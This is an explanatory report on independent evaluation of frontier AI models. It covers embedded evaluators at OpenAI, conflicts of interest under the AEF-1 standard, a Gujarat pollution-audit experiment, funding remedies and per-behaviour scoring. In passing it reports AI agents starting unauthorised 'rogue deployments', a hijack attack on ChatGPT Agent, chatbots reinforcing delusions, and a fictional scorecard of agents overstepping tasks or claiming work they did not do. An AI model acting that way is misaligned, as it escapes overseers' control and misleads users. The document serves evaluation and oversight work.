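The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026 for a workshop on embedded evaluation, defines such evaluation by the evaluators' "employee-like access" to the provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic had pledged in September to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge that also included employee-like access.

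Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and several people who work for evaluators. The signatories want every frontier developer to embed outside evaluators under five minimum conditions.

First, evaluators should be independent. No developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its reward depend on its findings, and the evaluator should have full editorial control. Second, a developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree with each other or with its staff. Third, evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the company's board without the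 company filtering what they say. The developer could remove material only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, including trade secrets, privacy and public safety.

The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation. A developer should not sue them over an unflattering conclusion, and their funding should be secure enough that they would not lose it over one. The fifth is that evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The signatories allow an exception for customers' sensitive data. They present all this as a supplement to wider public transparency, since a few embedded teams cannot examine everything.

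#### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

The agreements OpenAI announced in November are a first test of these conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining the company's own alignment tests. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to many records of earlier training and testing. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace.

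OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team. It also decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or Transluce can take them directly to the committee.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI may ask it to remove trade secrets "and other non-public information". That category is much broader than the one in the open letter, since almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The board committee will receive the full version, including any findings on internal-only models that the public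 will not see.

Apollo's agreement provides for six people to work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not request removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule prevents offhand remarks from being published as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report if no document supports it.

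Critics focused on the evaluators' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. This rule might deter an employee with a serious concern from speaking up. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

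Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators examine and gives each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation discloses that it has sued OpenAI.) Some difference in terms is reasonable, because Transluce is checking tests and METR is studying a training run. The objection about scope is stronger, because OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which an AAL-2 audit would include.

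Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised in September. The pilots are still a real improvement over sending a model questions for a few days, and thezvi, who makes the same criticism of the access, welcomes them as a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

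#### Growing close to the host

Longer stays allow evaluators to find things they would miss on a short visit. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They began with two days on site and had six in all, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. With several months, they could have read more of it themselves. Employees can also tell evaluators about problems they would not have known to look for.

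Evaluators may begin to see the company as its staff do. They share an office with people they like, learn why each compromise seemed necessary, and may hope for another invitation or a job. This is the familiarity threat that certification bodies are supposed to watch for under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Even honest evaluators may describe a fault more gently without noticing. The developer can also apply pressure. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and worries that other employees will now be more guarded with evaluators.

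An evaluator can reduce the danger by rotating its staff, so that nobody stays long enough to see the developer's employees as colleagues. It can also require a waiting period before a member of its team takes a job with the developer, or before a former employee of the developer joins the team. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include such waiting periods and conflict disclosures, and the AI Office plans to discuss waiting periods and rotation at its workshop in January 2027. Someone who has never worked at the company could also check the draft report against the evidence.

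Deeper access seems worth the risk that an evaluator will grow too close to the developer. Without that access, even a fully independent evaluator could not have discovered what the edits to o3's reasoning revealed. If a report is too lenient, a second evaluator can challenge it, but only if the evidence is published. If the developer can remove the evidence from the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator has grown too close.

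### Three borderline cases

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart do well on organisational and financial independence, because no developer owns them and governments pay their staff. They can also do demanding work. In 2025 the American body, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the institute's team combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

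OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the agreements behind this work as voluntary. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could offer less access next time, or none. The institute's budget does not depend on the developer, but it might be left with no unreleased models to test, so its experts could feel some pressure to keep relations friendly. A legal right to test models before release would remove that pressure, but the institute would still not be independent of ministers, who may want a domestic AI company to succeed.

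In the summer of 2025, the rival laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each used its own tests and published its own findings, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Neither owned the other or depended on it as a client. On the four questions, each was largely independent of the developer whose models it tested, and had the technical skill to do the work well.

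But a rival has a stake in the results, because it gains customers if the other company's model looks dangerous. When two companies test each other, each also has a reason to be gentle, because the other is about to publish findings on its models. When they tested each other's models, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, but reported worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models respected the order of priority among instructions but did less well against jailbreaks.

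These findings show no obvious favouritism in either direction, although one exchange is too little to establish how rivals generally behave. The companies also tested models that were already public, so the exercise could not inform the decision to release them. A rival's report is a useful technical second opinion. It deserves more weight when the rival publishes its tests and an evaluator with no competing product can repeat them.

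Suppose a non-profit spends $5 million a year on evaluations and receives $3.5 million of it from one developer. It has no shareholders, it chooses its own tests, and its contract forbids the developer from changing its reports. It therefore meets the organisational, methodological and editorial criteria for independence. It fails the financial one because, if the developer left and nothing replaced the money, its $1 million in savings would last less than four months.

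Its charitable status does not solve this problem. Even a director with no interest in getting rich may worry about the jobs of 30 colleagues and decide that an ambiguous result does not justify a confrontation. Savings of $3.5 million would give the organisation a year to find other clients or cut its costs, and a guaranteed multi-year grant could do the same. Until it has one or the other, readers should treat its favourable findings about that developer with more caution than its findings about anyone else.

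## Conflicts of interest: disclosure, payment and the choice of evaluator

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when a relationship or a prospect gives it a reason to favour a particular result. The term describes the evaluator's situation rather than its conduct, so a tester who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if she reports every failure she finds. Work can also be biased without a conflict, for example when a tester with no ties to the company dislikes it. The Association for Information Systems' guidance for academic journals (AIS, 2026) distinguishes actual conflicts, which exist in the mind of the person with the interest, from perceived ones, which exist in the mind of an observer. The association relies on professional judgement because both are hard to measure objectively.

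METR's conflict policy requires staff to write down the full details of a possible conflict of interest and what the people involved contributed to the work. Staff then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes this test and suggests that METR and similar organisations might fail it.

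Readers have to consider an evaluator's circumstances because the evaluation itself seldom reveals bias. Suppose a tester who owns shares in a developer asks its model 200 times for help with a toxin and gets six useful answers. She can stop there or try another 200 times with better prompts. She can count a half-useful answer as a success or a failure, and call a rate of 3% "rare" or "repeated". She could defend any of these choices, and nobody could show that her shares had influenced them.

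### How an interest reaches a finding

Fees are the most familiar source of conflicts of interest. Even a fee that the developer pays regardless of the result can influence a finding, because the evaluator wants the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many evaluators are small and therefore at risk of depending on the companies they assess. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An AI evaluator that also sold a developer security software would have a similar reason to stay silent about problems it found.

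Evaluators recruit some of their technical staff from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that these people usually cannot sell their equity (shares or options) for a certain period. A former employee could therefore be testing a model whose failure would reduce her own savings. Shares in a competitor would instead give her a reason to exaggerate a fault.

Past and prospective jobs create different conflicts of interest. An evaluator who used to work for the developer may feel loyal to old colleagues or resent them, and may be reluctant to criticise a safeguard he helped to design. An evaluator who hopes to join the developer has more to lose from an unwelcome finding, and might leave a doubtful result out of the summary or soften a hostile question to the manager who will interview him.

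*Family and social ties* can create a conflict of interest with or without a financial side. A tester's husband may hold the developer's shares, or a tester may accept a friend's explanation of an odd result without checking it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with staff from AI laboratories. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks the accountants' rules would probably require METR to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

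*Donors' holdings* can create a conflict of interest when an evaluator is a charity funded by people who also own part of an AI company. Even if a donor asks for nothing, the evaluator's director can guess which projects would please them, and the donor still decides which organisations survive by choosing which to fund. Donors may also push findings towards alarm, since a foundation that exists to prevent AI catastrophes may be more likely to renew a grant after a frightening result than after an unremarkable one.

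The hope of being invited back affects even evaluators that refuse fees. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing risk, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of model use, which normally cost money). METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would harm more than one project. Both sides know this without anyone making a threat.

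### What AEF-1 forbids and what it asks evaluators to disclose

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and a group at Princeton University among the Forum's founding members, and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. The Forum had twelve members by November 2026. AEF-1 also covers access, freedom of analysis, reporting and the protection of sensitive information.

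Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the developer, which it calls the "system provider", from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. A developer that appointed the evaluator's board would plainly break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a developer that supplied most of the evaluator's income, since the evaluator might argue that this gave the developer influence but not control.

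Section 2.4 instead requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any other potential conflict that is relevant to the evaluation, but the evaluator can comply without ending the conflict. One provision covers a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and another covers people working on the evaluation who also work for the developer or one of its direct competitors. A checklist at the back restates such provisions as questions, including whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for these companies.

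The general duty to disclose conflicts of interest is broad enough to cover a job offer or a brother's shares, but the evaluator decides whether they are relevant. The checklist leaves less to the evaluator's discretion and makes reports easier to compare, but if a question is too narrow, an accurate "no" can falsely reassure a reader. Much of the argument over AEF-1 depends on whether evaluators treat the checklist as the minimum they must disclose or as everything they must disclose.

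Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an evaluator has disclosed its conflicts of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to evaluation projects using public documents. Because the contracts were confidential, its judgements on access and independence rested on what outsiders could observe. A contract might, for example, promise an evaluator further work. If the published report left this out, an outsider comparing it with the checklist could not detect the omission.

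### SecureBio's practices

SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for money to cover the cost of the assessment in some engagements with commercial firms and accepts none in others, and it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it gives no developer organisational or financial control over its research. A separate policy covers its other conflicts of interest.

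Payment that only covers costs gives SecureBio less of a motive to seek more work than a large profit would. Some motive remains if those costs include salaries, because people whose jobs depend on the work have a reason to want more of it. Since developers pay for some evaluations and not others, readers also have to check each report to learn whether the developer paid for it. Stating the amount and its share of SecureBio's income would help them judge how much the payment mattered.

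SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but has no authority to conceal poor performance. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the public does not see only the excerpts the developer selects. It also publishes corrections.

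Other practices limit the favours an evaluator could do for a client. SecureBio keeps some tasks, known as a holdout set, to itself and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. A much better score on the shared tasks would suggest contamination. SecureBio also places canary strings in its tests, distinctive pieces of text that help it trace leaks into public material. It bars firms from training on its tests, withholds solutions to the private ones and reports only overall scores, so that a developer cannot train its model to pass particular questions. An evaluator that wants to be invited back might be careless about these precautions, and clear rules help colleagues notice when it is.

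These rules still depend on SecureBio to enforce them, but outsiders can compare each report with SecureBio's specific promises. SecureBio also says it will record changes to its practices in a dated log.

### Six objections, and METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bak-Coleman's post of 28 November 2026 was more about the Forum's members than its standard. He argued that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities create supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He mapped these connections with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report errors. People involved in the Forum then contacted him and pointed to AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence. He responded on 3 December with a second post, about the standard.

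*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) opens with a fictional founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation. Its money comes from a charity run by their father, who had been asked to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that a harsh report would end his invitations, so he writes a kind one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

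His comparison of AEF-1 with the one-page conflict policy used by medical journals is unfair, since AEF-1 covers much more than conflicts. He has a stronger point when he complains that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and so ignore a large literature on conflicts of interest. The objections about particular gaps deserve separate answers.

**Recent employment.** The word "simultaneously" excludes past jobs, however recent. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR disclosed in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it had hired a researcher directly from OpenAI. About six months later, METR credited that person in a report assessing OpenAI and other companies, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's checklist. He gives a similar example from Transluce, where a co-author of a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o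 had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card.

The general duty in section 2.4 could cover both cases, but the checklist question did not. METR had not hidden the hire, though a reader of the later report would have needed to know where to look. The case also does not show that METR softened its finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the participating companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without the company's permission. Bak-Coleman is right about the gap, and the Forum could close it by specifying a number of years in the question.

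In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bak-Coleman reports, with a link to METR's disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which did not cover job talks, but it told readers about the conflict in its disclosure. A simple question could cover such conflicts. For example, Auburn University asks staff on its *Conflicts of Interest & Commitment* form about the past 12 months and anything they expect in the next 12.

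The talks matter more because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

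The direction of the finding doesn't show whether the job talks had any effect. An evaluator trying to please the company would be unlikely to criticise its own report, but rapid progress might appeal to investors even as it worries people concerned about safety. METR could have avoided the question by removing the evaluator from the assessment when the talks began. If that person's knowledge was essential, a colleague without the conflict could have checked the analysis.

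**Control by a competitor.** Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the developer being tested from controlling the evaluator but does not mention control by the developer's competitors. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI's models on that ground. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

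The Forum's open letter is stricter. Its condition on ownership and governance applies to frontier AI companies in general, so it would rule out an evaluator controlled by a developer's rival. A small stake would still be handled through disclosure. AI evaluators could copy a middle course from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. When these groups write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations. Similarly, a Goodfire researcher could explain how to examine a model's internals while someone else decided what the results meant.

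**Relatives, friends and colleagues.** The founder's gift of shares to his sister illustrates this objection. Rules in other fields do not always cover siblings either. NQF's *National Institute of Health COI Standard Operating Procedures April 2024* (2024), which covers research funded by the US government, counts the financial interests of an investigator's spouse and dependent children, so an adult sister's shares would fall outside its definition. Asking staff about any close relative's substantial interests would cover those shares, though staff may not know what their relatives own.

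Friendships are harder to define. METR disclosed its social ties and shared building, which a question about shares or employment would not have covered. But readers cannot tell from a general statement about "some staff" whether a particular manager's friend tested that manager's model. METR could check this privately when it chooses the team, without publishing a list of staff friendships.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the threat of evaluators losing future access. This is largely true, because a standard written by evaluators cannot compel a developer to invite them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

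METR's record is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. Despite its unwelcome findings in May 2026, Anthropic invited it back in August and OpenAI signed an agreement with it in November. However, outsiders cannot see what an evaluator decided to leave out. In the November assessment, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. METR said so, and an Anthropic co-founder replied that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may be right, but METR still needed Anthropic's permission to show the public its evidence.

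The last objection is that a donor can hold an undisclosed stake in an AI company. METR refuses developers' money, but donations fund it, so the objection still applies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities linked to BP and Shell funded the bodies that assessed oil companies. He expects the reply that some donors have transferred their holdings to charitable vehicles and some former AI employees have sold their shares, but he argues that the structure would still weaken public trust.

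A donor's influence on a single result is less direct than a client's, since the money passes through a charity and the donor may never learn of the test. But if several evaluators rely on the same few donors, they may share the same blind spots, and a second opinion from one of them would add less than it seems to. A list of donors' names would not be enough to reveal this. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised a United Nations panel for naming its funders without giving the amounts, the conditions or individual members' interests. They also said that such gaps are not evidence of capture, meaning control by the interests a body is supposed to judge, and the same caution applies to the Forum's members.

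### Changing who chooses and pays: the Gujarat experiment

Better disclosure would tell readers about a conflict of interest but leave the evaluator dependent on its client. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there had to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory normally hired its own auditor, so an auditor known for reporting bad results honestly could expect to lose business.

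*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to try another system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system, while the others continued to hire auditors as before.

For the selected factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them at a fixed rate from a central pool. They also arranged back-checks, in which technical staff repeated the auditor's measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors could earn more by reporting accurately.

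Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring more honest people.

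The treated factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings. Because the researchers chose the treated factories at random, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between companies that happened to choose strict or lenient auditors. The experiment cannot separate the effects of each change, since the treated factories received randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together.

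#### From chimneys to models

The Gujarat results support the worry that evaluators may shade their findings when the tested company controls their next job. They also show that different incentives can change the behaviour of the same professionals. Neither lesson is specific to pollution auditing, and a small AI evaluator with one large client faces a similar temptation. But nobody has run the same experiment on AI evaluators, and the size of the effect could be very different. Gujarat's auditors had been reporting falsely on a large scale, and there is no comparable evidence of false reporting by AI evaluators.

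Random assignment would be much harder for AI evaluations than for pollution audits, because there are few evaluators and they specialise. Many auditors can measure particles in a chimney, but SecureBio's biologists cannot do the work of Irregular's hackers. If only three organisations could run a certain test, a developer would soon be assigned each of them again, so each would still care about its reputation with that developer. The assigning body could choose at random among those qualified for each risk, but for some risks it might find only one.

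Back-checks also work best when everyone agrees on what to measure. A second technician can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Two teams could likewise put a fixed set of questions to a model, provided they used the same version and scored refusals the same way. Open-ended attacks are harder to back-check. If a second team cannot reproduce a jailbreak, the first may have exaggerated, the second may lack skill, or the developer may have changed the model between the two tests. An AI back-check would therefore need a frozen version of the model and the first team's complete records.

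The Gujarat regulator also had legal power over the factories. An assigned AI evaluator with no right of entry would still need the developer's permission to begin, and a truthful report would change little if the developer could ignore it.

### What each remedy can close

Some of the available remedies restrict individual testers, some restrict the evaluator's business, and others take choices away from the developer.

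| Remedy | Conflicts it closes | Conflicts it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None, but it lets readers discount a finding | All of them |
| Recusal, in which a person with a conflict leaves the project | That person's shares, job prospects and family ties | The organisation's fees, donors and need for access |
| Cooling-off period between jobs | Very recent jobs and immediate moves to the developer | Shares kept from an old job, lasting friendships, fees, donors and access |
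| Fee cap | Heavy financial dependence on one client | Smaller fees, access, donors and staff interests |
| Refusing payment | Fees from developers | Donors, free access and tokens, and staff interests |
| Pooled industry fund | Direct payment by the tested company and its choice of evaluator | Staff interests, access, and pressure from the contributors as a group |
| Assignment by a third body | The hope that a kind report will win the next contract from the developer | Staff interests, donors, and access if the developer can refuse it |

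Disclosure takes little effort, and an evaluator can adopt it without anyone else's agreement. It gives readers a reason to seek a second opinion, but it does not tell them how far to adjust a score. Recusal is better for serious conflicts that one person can avoid, such as job talks or a large shareholding. It is easy if a colleague can do the work, but much harder if the organisation has only one specialist.

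AI companies employ many of the people who know how to test the most capable models, so a four-year cooling-off period for former employees would also exclude many useful experts. It would be more practical to require them to disclose their past employment for four years and ban them from assessing their former employer for a shorter period. Someone who still holds shares in the company has a conflict however long ago they left, so they would need to sell the shares where possible, or stay off the project until a sale was allowed.

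A cap on fees from any one client can greatly reduce an evaluator's income. The non-profit described in the previous section received $3.5 million of its $5 million income from one developer. If no client could provide more than 20% of its income and its other income remained $1.5 million, it could accept only $375,000 from that developer. Its total income would fall to $1.875 million, and it would probably have to lay off staff. An established evaluator could meet the cap more easily than a new one, so a regulator might phase it in.

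An evaluator that refuses payment from developers still needs money. METR can work without compensation because it has donors, and few other evaluators could count on the same support. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to sustain the whole field. An evaluator that turned down a developer's fee but accepted a grant from one of that developer's shareholders might gain little independence.

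Koivula and Tlaie propose a common AI Assessment Fund. Leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in July 2025 at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund, not the tested company, would select and pay the evaluator. Evaluators would have to meet set criteria and move to another company after a certain period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

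This would remove the most obvious financial dependence, but the proposal has the developers' own Frontier Model Forum bring the founders together and supply the first money. The companies could still threaten to reduce their contributions if they disliked the fund's choices. A legal duty to pay would weaken that threat, as would a board on which no group of developers could outvote the other members. Individual evaluators would still need the same rules on shares and job offers, since a salary from the fund would not stop them from hoping to work for a company they evaluate.

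A public agency that assigned evaluators could go further than the fund if it also had a legal right of access. The developer could then not choose a friendly evaluator or punish a critical one by refusing the next test. Ministers might still put pressure on the agency, so it would need to publish how it chose evaluators and explain any exceptions. If a failed score could also stop a launch, developers would have a stronger reason to try to influence the agency.

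A fund could start with a small trial that uses only part of the system. It could take one set of biology questions, choose one of two or three qualified evaluators at random, and pay that evaluator a fixed fee. Another evaluator could then repeat a random part of the test on the same frozen model. Large differences between their results would show where the test needed clearer instructions and where the fund should ask an evaluator for an explanation.

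## Recording a score for each behaviour

A tester with a conflict of interest has much less room to favour a model if she writes down before the test what counts as a failure, how many attempts she will make and who will judge them. Others can then check her result without having to trust her.

A scored behaviour is a type of model conduct that an evaluator has defined precisely enough to count how often it occurs. The evaluator reports a separate score for each behaviour because a model may be very reliable on one and unreliable on another.

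### From a concern to a count

If a company's customers complain that an AI model "goes too far" when it works on their computers, the evaluator needs to define that behaviour, because two testers could watch the same session and disagree about whether it had happened. The definition might be "acting outside the authorised task", meaning that the model changes, deletes or sends something its instructions did not cover. A clumsy edit to the right file would not count, and neither would asking for permission.

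The evaluator then writes *scenarios*, situations in which the model could misbehave in this way. In one, a user asks the model to fix a program, and the quickest fix would change a file in a colleague's folder. If the scenarios gave the model no reason to misbehave, it would pass without having shown any restraint.

A *rubric* is a set of marking rules that settles borderline cases in advance. If the model tries to change the colleague's file and a password stops it, the attempt might count as a failure, while reading the file might not.

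A *trial* is one complete run of a scenario, for example from the user's first instruction until the model stops or has taken 50 steps. The length of a trial can decide the result. In a risk assessment of chatbots and teenagers' mental health, Common Sense Media (2025) found that strong performance in single exchanges masked failures in longer conversations. Models often gave suitable, scripted replies to a clear first message, so an evaluator who ended the trial after that first reply would have recorded a pass.

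The *grader* applies the rubric to each trial. A simple program can compare the files the model changed with a list of permitted ones. Deciding whether a message misled the user takes judgement, so the evaluator would use a person or another AI model. The *score* is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. If the model fails 12 of 400 trials, it scores 3%.

### How often, how bad and how able

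The 3% failure rate counts every failure equally, whether the model corrected a spelling mistake in a colleague's notes or deleted customer records. The evaluator therefore grades severity separately, perhaps on a scale from "no lasting effect" to "irreversible". Combining rate and severity into one index would be unwise, because enough spelling corrections would then score as badly as deleting customer records.

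A capability score measures how well a model can do something. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench showed that it could attack a browser, but not how often it would attack something without permission. Refusals can hide a model's knowledge, so it also helps to test capability separately from safeguards. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* separates them in its outline of a project to make biological tests comparable. A low capability score helps to rule out an ability only if the test could have detected it and the testers drew out the model's best performance. A good safeguard score applies only to the controls as they were configured for the test.

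A rate also depends on how many chances the model gets. If each attempt has a 3% chance of producing a failure and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The ten-attempt figure matters for jailbreaks, because an attacker can keep trying, but it would mislead a customer who runs a task once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators on automated tests, in July 2026. The network asks evaluators to document how they combine repeated attempts and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

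### Transluce's mental health scores

In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in mental health crises. It covered over 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The conversations averaged about 20 messages each, so they could catch failures that a single exchange would miss. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce measured each model on 14 behaviours. Because each behaviour has its own score, a reader can compare all the models on one behaviour or follow one model across all the behaviours.

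The separate scores mattered because helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. A model might urge a user to seek support and then write the farewell note the user had asked for. A single grade for the reply could not show both. Transluce found that newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most remained too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing and similar tasks. GeekWire reported a comparable split in a benchmark from the company Mpathic. GPT-5.2 was the best model at avoiding harm but, according to the evaluators, was not always proactive enough.

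Press summaries can omit this detail. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reported that earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats. That figure is the highest rate in the group, so a reader needs the full grid of scores to learn how a typical older model behaved.

The scenarios came partly from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Transluce was testing. Both companies scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more lifelike. Relying on the companies for this was probably worthwhile, since invented users can be unrealistic. But Transluce did not receive the conversations themselves, so it could not fully check whether the patterns were typical.

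SIM-VAIL, an automated method developed by researchers from several universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI, spread fewer conversations over many kinds of user. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a test of nine chatbots with 30 user profiles and 13 kinds of risk. The researchers ran 810 conversations, an average of three for each pairing of chatbot and profile. Across all the conversations, concerning behaviour was most common with simulated psychosis and mania, but three conversations are far too few to measure how often a given chatbot fails a given kind of user.

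### A record of ten behaviours

The following fictional record covers an AI model that works on office computers. An evaluator tested ten behaviours in 400 trials each.

| Behaviour | Failures in 400 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acts outside the authorised task | 12 | 3% |
| Claims to have done work it did not do | 3 | 0.75% |
| Hides an error from the user | 0 | 0% |
| Switches off a monitoring tool | 0 | 0% |
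| Copies passwords it finds | 0 | 0% |
| Contacts outsiders without permission | 0 | 0% |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 0 | 0% |
| Reveals private data | 0 | 0% |
| Alters the tests that check its work | 0 | 0% |
| Continues after the user tells it to stop | 0 | 0% |

The pooled rate is 15 failures in 4,000 trials, or 0.375%, which is an eighth of the 3% rate for the worst behaviour. A customer whose work often puts the model near other people's files should care about the 3% rate. The developer could also halve the pooled rate without changing the model, by adding ten easy behaviours that the model never gets wrong. The rate would then be 15 in 8,000, or about 0.19%.

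A score of zero failures also needs careful interpretation, because a model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would usually get through 400 without a failure. A confidence interval shows which failure rates are still consistent with the result.

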